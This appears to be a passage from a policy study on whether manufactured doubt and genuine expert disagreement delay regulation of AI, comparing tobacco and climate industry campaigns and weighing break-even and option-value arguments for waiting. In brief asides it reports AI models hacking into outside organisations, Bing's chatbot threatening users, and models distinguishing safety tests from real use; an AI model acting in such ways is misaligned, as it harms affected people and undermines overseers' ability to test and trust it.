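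Let *p* be the probability that scientists give to the pollution being harmful. After *m* industry reports, citizens put the probability at

*q* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)λ^*m*)

where λ is a number greater than 1 that measures how persuasive each report is. The formula is simpler in terms of odds: each report divides the odds of harm by λ. Suppose λ is 2, so that each report halves the odds, and the industry wants citizens to think there is only a 30% chance of harm.

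| Scientists' probability of harm | Reports needed to bring citizens down to 30% |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0 |
| 50% | 1.2 |
| 70% | 2.4 |
| 90% | 4.4 |
| 97% | 6.2 |
| 99% | 7.9 |

The industry spends nothing while scientists think harm is unlikely, because regulation will be light anyway. As scientists grow more worried, the industry buys more reports and keeps public concern from rising. It doesn't reduce concern further, because the slightly looser rules it would gain aren't worth the price of another report.

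As scientists become more certain of harm, the industry eventually stops funding reports all at once. If scientists are 99% sure of harm, the first report lowers citizens' estimate by only one percentage point, to 98%, while the sixth lowers it by 15 points, from 76% to 61%. The industry would have to pay for several reports that have little effect before it reached the effective ones. Past some level of scientific certainty, the whole campaign costs more than it is worth, and when the industry stops, citizens suddenly adopt the scientists' view. In one of Bramoullé and Orset's examples, which uses a slightly different λ, the industry begins when scientists put the probability of harm at 30% and stops when they reach 97%.

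Bramoullé and Orset's model predicts a long delay followed by an abrupt change, which partly fits the history of the Global Climate Coalition. BP left the coalition within a year of the IPCC's 1995 finding, and the coalition moved from disputing the science to warning about costs. Bramoullé and Orset left direct lobbying out of their model, but suspected that an industry would lobby much more once it stopped spreading doubt. The coalition's work in the Senate in 1997 is consistent with that suspicion.

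The model fits tobacco less well, because the companies went on disputing the harm for decades after the 1964 report. One likely reason is that they could lose billions in lawsuits from sick customers, so they had reason to keep paying for doubt even if it no longer affected regulation. A Brown & Williamson lawyer wrote in 1978 that the industry's research effort had included finding scientists and doctors who might testify in court or before legislators.

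In the same model, governments may not want to settle the question either. A government that cares about how well off citizens feel benefits when they are wrongly reassured, so it may fund too little research, or fund the amount that best helps the industry reassure them. Bramoullé and Orset found that letting an independent agency control research funding reduces the damage.

### How much delay did doubt cause?

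Many historians think doubt greatly delayed regulation. Naomi Oreskes argues in Scientific American's *To Understand How Science Denial Works, Look to History* that the tobacco industry's tactics held off effective measures against smoking long after the evidence was clear. *Merchants of Doubt*, her 2010 book with Erik Conway, extends the argument to acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change. They rely heavily on the companies' documents, which show executives planning to create doubt and believing it worked. Brulle likewise notes that the United States took no successful action to limit carbon emissions while the Global Climate Coalition existed.

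Those documents are better evidence of what the companies wanted than of what they achieved, because public relations consultants have an incentive to tell clients that a campaign succeeded. Brulle acknowledges that other coalitions, large corporations and think tanks were also influencing climate policy, which makes it hard to isolate this coalition's effect.

The clearest measurement of delay is for a single report, the EPA's assessment of second-hand smoke. Landman and Glantz (2009) write that Philip Morris's "sand in the gears" strategy held it up by two and a half years, until December 1992. The strategy used political and administrative tactics as well as doubt, and a member of Congress, Thomas Bliley, helped to carry it out. Bero adds that the sheer number of comments from the industry probably slowed the agency down.

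The dates of the US tobacco laws suggest that doubt mattered more at first than later. Congress required no cigarette warning for more than 15 years after the 1950 studies, then passed a warning law within 18 months of the Surgeon General's report. That timing is consistent with legislators having waited for an authoritative verdict. But the warning was mild, and Congress took another 44 years to give a federal agency broad power over cigarettes. Uncertainty about lung cancer is unlikely to explain most of that second delay, since the government had officially accepted the link in 1964.

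Smoking would have been difficult to regulate even if the companies had admitted its harms in 1954. Roughly four in ten American adults smoked in the mid-1960s, including many doctors and legislators, and the companies made large political contributions. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that obstacles like these might have slowed tobacco laws even without a campaign of doubt. They think their model and the historical evidence together suggest that doubt was an important cause of the delay, but they don't estimate how many years it added.

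Other countries offer only a rough comparison with the United States, where the doubt campaign began, because the companies eventually recruited scientists in Europe, Asia and Latin America as well. The United States required warnings on cigarette packets five years before they appeared in Britain. British companies also tried to avoid laws by offering voluntary agreements. A 1989 planning document shows that a large UK-based company knew such agreements did not work, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. Norway had a far smaller tobacco industry, but its ban on tobacco advertising did not take effect until 1975.

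Climate policy provides better comparisons between countries, because organised denial was much weaker in most of western Europe than in the United States. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Norway and Sweden followed in 1991, more than four years before the IPCC reported a discernible human influence on the climate. The United States still had no national carbon tax or cap on emissions in 2026. That gap of 35 years is the best evidence from abroad that denial made a difference, but the Nordic countries had other advantages. Norway and Sweden already got most of their electricity from hydropower or nuclear plants, and Nordic voters were used to high taxes.

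Economic costs also caused much delay in Europe, where denial of climate science played little part. The European Commission proposed a joint carbon and energy tax in 1992, but member governments never agreed to it, partly because they feared their industries would lose out to foreign competitors. In December 2018 the French government cancelled an increase in fuel taxes after weeks of "yellow vest" protests, which were mainly about the cost of living. Germany's main parties accepted climate science, yet a 2020 law allowed coal power to continue until 2038, largely to protect workers and mining regions. Norway taxed carbon at home but remained one of the world's largest exporters of oil and gas.

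The events around the Kyoto Protocol support the same conclusion. Many of the 95 senators who voted for the Byrd-Hagel resolution accepted that people were warming the planet, and the resolution was about developing countries and the US economy. After the treaty was signed, the Global Climate Coalition, whose members had the most to lose from it, tried to raise money for another publicity campaign. Most members saw no need because they expected the Senate to block the treaty anyway.

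## Whether AI companies follow the tobacco and climate pattern

Tobacco and oil companies privately knew that their critics were largely right, paid for dissent, and disputed findings that most independent scientists accepted. These three signs help distinguish manufactured doubt from ordinary scepticism. None is enough alone, because executives can sincerely disagree with most scientists and companies fund plenty of sound research. AI companies show few of these signs about human extinction, which several of their leaders publicly treat as a real danger. Their arguments against regulation look more like those of tobacco and oil companies.

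People have feared since at least 2018 that AI companies would copy the tobacco industry. Some large technology companies were already trying to build human-level AI by then. These companies had a financial reason to avoid regulation, and they would not have needed to recruit many sceptics. Many computer scientists already disliked talk of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, because AI research had lost funding in earlier decades after grand promises failed. Many leading experts also worked for the companies that might build it, whereas cigarette makers never employed most of the leading experts on lung cancer. But in 2018 there was no sign of advertising campaigns or organised attacks against worried researchers.

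### What the companies know and what they say

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) draws lessons for AI from the tobacco and energy industries. Governor Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. One of its examples is the American Petroleum Institute, which commissioned a study in 1968 that linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down climate risks, six months after an engineer told its private task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

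AI companies have often published warnings about catastrophic risk of the kind that the oil industry kept private. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks, and Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei and Sam Altman called for slower AI progress after Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models had hacked into outside organisations.

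A company can admit a general danger while hiding a particular test result. The most damaging tobacco documents became public only after decades, largely through lawsuits, so the lack of similar documents from AI companies is weak evidence that none exist. Bommasani and colleagues found that the AI industry was opaque in key areas, and they recommended independent assessments and whistleblower protections. They also said they were not accusing AI companies of having the same motives as tobacco and oil companies.

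A company can also admit a danger and still oppose a strong rule against it. When Congress was preparing the first cigarette warning, tobacco companies lobbied for a single mild line and resisted stronger warnings, including a South Dakota proposal to print a skull and crossbones on every packet. An AI company could similarly agree that its models are dangerous and then try to limit a law to disclosure requirements. That would delay effective regulation even if nobody disputed the science.

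Some companies that build AI dispute the harms of their other products. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, notes that when plaintiffs accused Meta and YouTube of designing addictive systems, the companies' experts argued in court that there was too little evidence to blame their products for harm. This resembles the tobacco companies' public position, but it would be manufactured doubt only if Meta and YouTube privately believed the evidence was good enough.

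### Whether they pay for dissent

Technology companies fund a great deal of AI research. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes academics who also draw company salaries, doctoral programmes with industry sponsors, and companies that control the data and computing power other researchers need. Companies also sponsor conferences on the harms of algorithms, including the one that accepted this study. These arrangements give companies many ways to influence researchers, but they don't show that companies have paid for scepticism about extinction risk. AI companies employ many people who worry about catastrophe, including those who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

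Birhane and colleagues listed 27 industry tactics for influencing AI regulation and looked for them in 100 news articles. They took 25 from a collection of articles about industry influence that researchers had compiled. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around three international AI summits and the EU's negotiations over the AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025. Two people read each article, and they found 249 instances of the tactics in total.

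The most common category was influence over public debate and knowledge, which includes publicity campaigns, exaggerating what AI can do and playing down its harms. The second most common was avoiding the law, for example by disregarding privacy, copyright, labour or antitrust rules or interpreting them contentiously. The researchers also recorded how people justified these tactics. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16% of the articles, complaints about red tape in 15%, and appeals to economic competitiveness in 12%. Warnings about the national interest, such as the risk of falling behind in an AI race, were also among the most common justifications.

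None of the 11 justifications the study identified is about extinction or the science of AI risk being too unsettled for regulation. The closest to an argument about unsettled science is that governments should let the technology mature before regulating it. The AI industry's arguments about innovation and foreign rivals resemble the Global Climate Coalition's arguments about cost and developing countries, but there was much less sign in the Reuters articles of a campaign against the science.

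The study can't show how common these tactics are, because the result depends heavily on which articles are chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters reports. The tactics were also hard to identify consistently. Before discussing their answers, the two readers chose exactly the same tactics for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The researchers count a government repeating industry arguments as industry influence, though some officials may have reached the same view independently. Birhane and colleagues say their results do not establish any effect on regulation.

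Companies can also send evidence directly to regulators, as the tobacco industry did when it flooded the EPA with comments on second-hand smoke. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for a similar pattern in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources.

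If AI companies were sending regulators many favorable studies, their comments would probably contain more citations than other people's. Tran and colleagues did not find this, so they found little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through public comments alone. But they excluded reports attached to comments, where a company might put its own research. They also counted citations without checking whether the sources were accurate, and they could not learn about private meetings from public comments. Earlier research they review found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters disproportionately influence final US rules.

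Sceptics can help an industry even if nobody pays them for their views. In *Weaponizing Uncertainty*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention, Oreskes describes four prominent physicists who attacked the science on both tobacco and climate change. She found that they acted mainly out of ideology, fearing that economic regulation would lead to communism. An AI company could likewise benefit from researchers who sincerely think fears of extinction are foolish or governments always regulate badly.

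### Whether they dispute an accepted finding

Tobacco companies disputed the link between smoking and lung cancer for decades after the US government had accepted it. There is no comparable finding about extinction from AI, so a company that calls extinction very unlikely agrees with many independent experts. But a company that denied that image generators can make fake nude pictures of real people would be disputing something anyone can check.

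The main difference between AI and the earlier cases is that researchers cannot directly test claims about future AI systems. They could check claims about smoking against patients' habits and claims about warming against later temperatures, but they cannot observe an AI system that does not exist or run a trial to find out how often superintelligence escapes human control. Research on current models can reveal warning signs, but experts disagree about how much they can infer from these signs about much more capable systems. They would probably disagree even if no company had ever tried to influence them.

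The LEAP panel gives some evidence that industry money isn't producing most of the disagreement. Professional background explained little of the spread in the panel's forecasts, whereas people who work for AI companies should differ noticeably from everyone else if industry money were the main cause. By contrast, ties to the tobacco industry predicted which reviews of the research found second-hand smoke harmless. The comparison is rough, because the LEAP analysis covered AI's progress and social effects in general, not just extreme outcomes, and AI companies may also influence the academics they fund.

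Oreskes describes two other signs of manufactured doubt, and the second is more useful for AI than the first. The first is where the doubters publish. She became suspicious of the four physicists partly because they raised their objections in *Fortune* and the *Wall Street Journal* rather than in scientific journals. In the AI debate, both sides make their case on podcasts, in open letters and in popular books, so the choice of outlet is weak evidence of anyone's motives. The second sign is that people who manufacture doubt treat anything short of complete certainty as a reason not to act, a standard that almost no forecast of AI could meet.

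Bramoullé and Orset's model offers a possible reason why AI companies might not have started a campaign of doubt yet. In one of their examples, the industry starts paying for doubt at 30%, far above the median AI expert's estimate of about 5%. The exact threshold depends on the model's assumptions, but by the same logic, AI companies could become more interested in doubt if experts became more worried. The model does not explain why a company would announce that its own product might be catastrophic.

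### The charge that warnings of extinction serve the industry

Some critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger rather than hiding it. Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that monitors automated decision-making, argues that AI executives talk about the end of civilisation to divert attention from existing harms. Politicians who were discussing discrimination and deepfakes in early 2023 soon began discussing extinction. On this view, the warnings make present harms look small and suggest that only the companies can control what they have built. He points out that even the nuclear industry, whose accidents can be catastrophic, has always played down its risks.

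Some independent scientists and editors also worry that talk of extreme AI risks diverts attention from present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people discuss extreme risks in public, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Even honest warnings could divert attention if politicians and journalists find extinction more interesting than biased software, so the editorial's argument does not depend on anyone being insincere.

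Several Republican members of Congress suspect a different motive. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts* (Prior, 2026) reports that Representative Troy Downing asked why executives who feared disaster did not stop work at their own companies. "There's something else going on there," he said. Representative Brad Knott was sceptical of big businesses that "want to leverage big government to suppress competition".

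Knott's suspicion has support in economics. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who argued that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but half for one that earns $20 million. The larger company might welcome the law even though it pays too.

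These accusations have different implications for regulatory delay:

| Accusation | What companies would say about catastrophe | Expected effect on regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Manufactured doubt | The danger is unproven | Delays rules on catastrophic risk |
| Diversion | The danger is more important than present harms | Delays rules on present harms |
| Suppressing competition | The danger requires strict rules | Speeds up rules that burden smaller rivals |

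A company could do more than one of these things at different times or with different audiences. But if companies issue the warnings mainly to suppress competition, they are trying to speed up regulation, so the warnings can't explain why Congress has failed to act. The accusation that companies want to suppress competition might help explain it, since it gives legislators a reason to distrust warnings they might otherwise have acted on.

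The evidence that talk of AI catastrophe diverts attention from present harms is mixed. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI catastrophes, and others read headlines about present harms, headlines about benefits, or none. In two of the experiments, the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms.

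One experiment hinted that reading about catastrophes diverts concern from present harms. People who had done so rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. A larger experiment, with 4,800 people, found a slight, statistically insignificant increase instead. Its participants also considered present harms more likely than existential ones. However, individuals can worry about two dangers at once more easily than a legislative committee can hold hearings on both. Researchers would need to examine legislatures' agendas and bills to test whether extinction has displaced other subjects there.

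The EU's record fits the diversion charge in one respect, because it kept its rules on catastrophic risk on schedule while postponing many of its rules on everyday harms. Kayser-Bril notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023 and then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. He says she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. But the EU gave practical reasons for the postponement, and the law that made it also banned "nudifier" apps. The EU also placed binding duties on the largest AI developers, which would be an odd result for companies that wanted to replace regulation with voluntary promises.

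California's SB 53 is poor evidence of a plan to suppress competition, because it spares small companies most of its costs. A licensing system that required expensive tests of every new model would fit Knott's suspicion much better, especially if large AI companies had helped write it.

Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have answered these accusations directly, but their public position contains a partial reply. Amodei and Altman could point to break-ins that their own companies' models have already carried out, rather than to speculation about the distant future. Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe models, which would apply to its own products.

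Another straightforward answer to Downing's question is that a company that stopped alone would lose customers and researchers to its rivals, and the world would be little safer if they carried on. A law could stop all of them at once. This argument may be sincere, but it is also convenient for a company, which can continue until there is a law. Kayser-Bril notes that no executive who called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 went on to follow one.

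The companies' record gives critics other reasons for suspicion. Dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter about the threats posed by AI. The consumer group Public Citizen replied that the industry had spent years trying to block regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*. A company that warns of disaster while opposing binding rules may not believe its own warnings, or it may believe them and still dislike a particular bill. Its lobbying on each bill would be better evidence of its sincerity than its general statements.

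Some companies may use the warnings for their own ends, but they did not invent them. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines could leave human intelligence far behind, and that people would need such machines to be docile. Many of the academics who now worry about extinction have no AI company to promote. The fact that an executive benefits from a warning is also not evidence for or against it.

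### How companies could exploit real disagreement

A company can benefit from a dispute it did not create. On a podcast by the Real Organic Project, Oreskes said the tobacco industry had learned from its own market research that confusion favours the status quo, because confused people carry on as before. Some members of Congress already react to AI in a similar way. When asked whether Congress should act before the end of 2026, Representative Ralph Norman said, "It's too complex a subject." Norman did not mention divided experts, but a company that wanted to delay a bill could easily cite their disagreement to reinforce this reaction.

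Requests for better evidence are one way to delay regulation, as Casper and colleagues warn. The hosts of Your Undivided Attention told Oreskes that OpenAI had responded to safety concerns from former employees by saying it believed in a science-based approach to AI risk. The hosts thought this made the critics sound like believers in science fiction. Oreskes was wary of the phrase and said it could be an excuse to put off regulation, but she wanted to know who was using it and what they meant.

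Internal documents would be the strongest evidence of exploitation. An email in which executives planned to promote sceptical researchers to stop a bill would be strong evidence even if every researcher was sincere. Documents could also support the diversion charge, for example if they showed executives discussing how to use talk of extinction to keep privacy or discrimination off the agenda. So far, critics of AI companies have mostly had to infer motives from public behaviour.

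Without such documents, researchers could compare what a company tells different audiences. Suppose a company tells investors that its next model will outperform human scientists, publishes a warning that the model could be dangerous, and then tells legislators that such systems are too speculative to regulate. These statements would be hard to reconcile. It would be equally revealing if a company expressed more doubt about the evidence whenever a bill neared a vote and less once the bill had failed, with no new research to explain the change.

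Researchers could also repeat the study of second-hand smoke reviews for papers about AI risk. They would record each paper's conclusion, its quality and its authors' ties to industry, including employment, grants and free computing power. If authors with ties to AI companies were much more likely to dismiss catastrophic risks than equally careful authors without such ties, industry influence would be a likely explanation. If they were more likely to emphasise those risks, the result would be more consistent with companies trying to divert attention or suppress competition. Companies may hire people who already share their views, so researchers would need to check whether authors changed their conclusions after forming those ties.

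Selective quotation would be easier to study, because public comments and testimony already show which experts companies cite. If companies that opposed a bill cited almost none of the many researchers who give extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, they would distort legislators' picture of expert opinion without misquoting anyone. Supporters of regulation can do the same by citing only the most worried experts. Tran and colleagues mention research which found that, of the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks, only 5% were cited by both parties' sides.

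To show that companies had delayed a law by exploiting the dispute, researchers would still have to trace an argument from a company to the legislators who blocked a bill, and show that it changed their minds rather than giving them an excuse to oppose the bill. The strongest evidence would come from legislators who had supported a similar bill earlier but withdrew their support after hearing from the company's chosen experts, while comparable colleagues who had not heard from those experts stayed in favour.

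## The view that waiting for better evidence is reasonable

Many people who ask for better evidence have nothing to gain from delay, although the request can be a delaying tactic. They think a government that can't tell how dangerous AI is should find out more before it restricts a useful technology. They can accept that expert disagreement has delayed regulation and still think the delay is reasonable.

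### Whether forecasts of extinction can guide policy

The most detailed argument against using the forecasts comes from the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who stops a company from releasing a model therefore owes the public an explanation. "Experts put the risk at 10%" is a good explanation only if the experts can say how they arrived at that number.

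Estimates of the extinction risk from AI rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Insurers can estimate risk from past cases, but AI has never caused an extinction, and the nearest comparisons, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, do not show whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids without having seen one hit, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. But the danger from AI depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a reliable theory of either.

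Even a good track record is little evidence of how well a forecaster judges rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives an answer below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under one common scoring method, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better score, and under another, about a trillion.

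They also suspect the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They mention reasons why forecasters might instead underestimate the risk, but argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom.

Officials may also misread risk estimates. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. But multiplying even a 1% risk by billions of lives gives an expected loss large enough to justify stopping AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs everything else.

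They still want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably make extinction more likely.

Tokson replied that their principle would invalidate a large share of existing law. Governments already act on rough estimates in their policies on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. Tokson also thinks forecasters can estimate the probability of human extinction from AI by breaking it into steps that have partial precedents, then multiplying the probabilities of the steps. The steps are that people build AI more capable than themselves, the AI does not share their goals, and it displaces them, as humans have displaced many other species.

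This method gives the forecast a basis but does not remove the disagreement. If reasonable estimates for each of the three steps range from 10% to 90%, their product ranges from 0.1% to 73%.

A government that leaves AI unregulated is still acting as if the danger were too small to justify a rule, even if it refuses to put a number on that danger. The principle about freedom can also support regulation, because a company that builds a dangerous system imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it and who could reasonably reject the belief that the system is safe.

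Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) suggests still consulting experts but asking them better questions. Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports a confidence of 1/6 in rolling a star, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides are blank, so the chance of a star could be as high as 4/6, which Lohn calls Plausibility. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance. If you had to name a single probability, you might say 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have stars.

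Two experts might both give a 25% chance of catastrophe even though one has solid evidence for that figure and the other has almost no evidence either way. Lohn therefore argues that policymakers should also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The answers would show whether research could narrow the range. But legislators could not use them to decide how to vote if there is little evidence either way (Belief close to zero and Plausibility close to one), which may well be the situation with AI.

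### How much evidence a rule should need

Governments have good reasons to want evidence before they regulate. Tran and colleagues note that in 2021 the Biden administration formally committed US agencies to making decisions guided by the best available science and data. Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani applied the idea to AI in *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024). They argued that policymakers should hold evidence of risk to a "high evidentiary standard" if they pursue "highly committal policy", because major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good.

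California politicians used a similar argument against SB 1047. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he said that California's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. This is some of the clearest evidence that scientific doubt can delay regulation, although politicians may not give their real reasons.

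Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new rules until people understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. If a chatbot only repeats weapon instructions that anyone can find with a search engine, restricting the chatbot achieves little.

Rules can also do harm before anyone enforces them. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites research that found patenting of implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law. An AI rule that discouraged medical research to a similar degree could lead to deaths, though nobody could identify which ones it had caused.

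In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve from month to month, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and major laws usually take years. A government that acts early may lock in an ineffective or harmful rule, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to those risks. They do not recommend either course.

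Laws that regulate AI models according to the computing power used to train them show how an early rule can go wrong. Since the EU adopted this approach in its AI Act, developers have improved models by giving them more computing power when they answer questions. Bengio and colleagues warn that this may make thresholds based on training computing power less effective. A legislature that waited might have chosen a better test, but it would have had no rule in the meantime.

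Waiting is less attractive because the evidence might not arrive, for reasons Bengio and colleagues explain. Researchers can't reliably explain why a model produces a particular answer, and models increasingly distinguish safety tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. Developers know more about their training data and internal test results than they publish. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, because the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

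Casper and colleagues argue that these gaps bias the evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers advise firms not to write down dangers, because the records could later appear in court. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and others have no precedent. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth, and the earlier successes had helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings.

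Demanding strong evidence before regulating can therefore prevent people from gathering it. Casper and colleagues propose treating two kinds of rule differently. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with AI, much like a ban on a food ingredient. *Process* rules limit how developers do it, for example by making them document their work, much like a requirement to print nutrition facts on food. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

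They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine by February 2025 and the United States had adopted one, a government AI safety institute. Hiscott (2025) adds in *Smokescreen* that leading developers already promise risk assessments and staged releases, so a law would mostly hold them to their own standards.

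Process rules have costs too. Casper and colleagues call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the dangers of AI, but a small developer might disagree, and officials could later use the reported information to justify stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that those rules would come only if the information persuaded policymakers they were needed. A more serious problem is that reports on today's models may reveal little about whether a much more capable system would escape control, so process rules are likely to provide better evidence about cyberattacks than about extinction.

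Casper and colleagues also criticise *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect. Those ties are a reason to check the argument, but they do not refute it. The critics also argue that the paper's milestones, such as a classification of AI risks, were so vague that nobody could tell when they had been met. This criticism is harder to answer, because policymakers could wait indefinitely if nobody says what evidence would be enough.

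The two camps disagree less than their slogans imply. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that expert disagreement can prompt policymakers to look for ways to produce evidence faster. Newsom's decisions also roughly fit the distinction between the two kinds of rule, since he rejected SB 1047 and a year later signed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. The argument for waiting could therefore explain why Congress has not limited the release of powerful models, but it is a much weaker explanation for why Congress has not required developers to report serious incidents.

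### When disagreement affects the decision

Legislators do not need to know the exact probability of a catastrophe. They need to know whether it is above the break-even probability, at which a rule's expected benefit equals its cost:

break-even probability = cost of the rule / (share of the risk it removes × cost of the catastrophe)

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, and a rule would remove a tenth of the risk. If the rule costs $100 billion, it is worth having when the probability of catastrophe is above 1%, which is $100 billion divided by a tenth of $100 trillion. An equally effective rule that costs $1 billion is worth having above 0.01%.

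| Forecast of catastrophe | Expected saving | Rule costing 1 | Rule costing 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | Not worth it | Worth it |
| 5% | 5 | Worth it | Worth it |
| 50% | 50 | Worth it | Worth it |

Disagreement about the probability leads experts to different conclusions about a rule only when their forecasts fall on both sides of its break-even probability. The highest forecast is 500 times the lowest, yet all three experts should support the cheaper rule. They split over the more expensive one because some of their forecasts are above its break-even probability of 1% and some are below. If a rule cost 60, its break-even probability would be 60% and all three should oppose it.

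Some real disagreements would straddle the 1% threshold. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk was below 1% and the median AI expert's was above it. The two groups could disagree about the rule that costs 1 without either being confused or dishonest.

Experts who agree on the probability may still disagree about the other numbers. If an expert who forecasts 5% thinks the first rule would remove only a hundredth of the risk, the break-even probability rises from 1% to 10%, and that expert should oppose the rule. Narayanan and Kapoor believe restrictions on AI development would make a catastrophe more likely. If a rule would do that, no forecast is high enough to justify it.

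People disagree just as much about how large a loss the catastrophe would be. If extinction counts as a loss of 100,000 instead of 1,000, because it also prevents future generations from existing, the first rule is worthwhile at any forecast above 0.01%. Someone who sets the loss high enough can justify almost any rule, and Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager. But a rule that imposes a small enough loss can be justified without the wager. The rule that imposes a loss of 0.01 is worthwhile at a forecast of 0.1% even if the loss from the catastrophe is only 1,000.

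### What waiting is worth

A rule may be worth having and still be worth postponing, because people may gain by putting off a decision until they know more. This gain is called *option value*.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a danger is real, and everyone will know for certain after one period. A rule costs 1 in each of two periods. If the danger is real, having the rule in both periods prevents harm worth 100. Let *s* be the share of that harm that only a rule in the first period can prevent, whether the harm occurs then or later.

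If legislators can repeal the rule, acting now costs 1 in the first period and saves 5% × 100 × *s*, or 5*s*, on average. After that they know whether the danger is real, and they will have the rule in the second period only if it is, whether or not they acted early. Acting now is therefore better if 5*s* is more than 1, meaning more than 20% of the danger falls in the first period.

If legislators can't repeal the rule, they must pay for it in the second period even if the danger proves to be imaginary. The chance that it is imaginary is 95%, so permanence adds an expected cost of 0.95. Acting now is then better only if 5*s* is more than 1.95, which means that more than 39% of the danger must fall in the first period. The 0.95 is the option value of waiting. Waiting has no option value if the rule can be repealed, because legislators can act now and still change their minds.

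In practice, a US statute is somewhere between the two. Trump cancelled Biden's order on AI testing in a day, but Congress has to pass a new bill to repeal a statute. Legislators who worry about being stuck with a bad rule can write in an expiry date. In the example, a rule that expired after the first period would bring the threshold back down from 39% to 20%.

The example also assumes that people learn the truth whatever legislators do. If they learn it only because of the rule, or only in its absence, the thresholds change:

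| When people learn whether the danger is real | Act now with a repealable rule if this much of the danger falls in the first period | The same for a permanent rule |
|---|---|---|
| After one period, whatever legislators do | Over 20% | Over 39% |
| Only if the rule is in force | Over 1% | Over 20% |
| Only if there is no rule | Over 39% | Over 39% |

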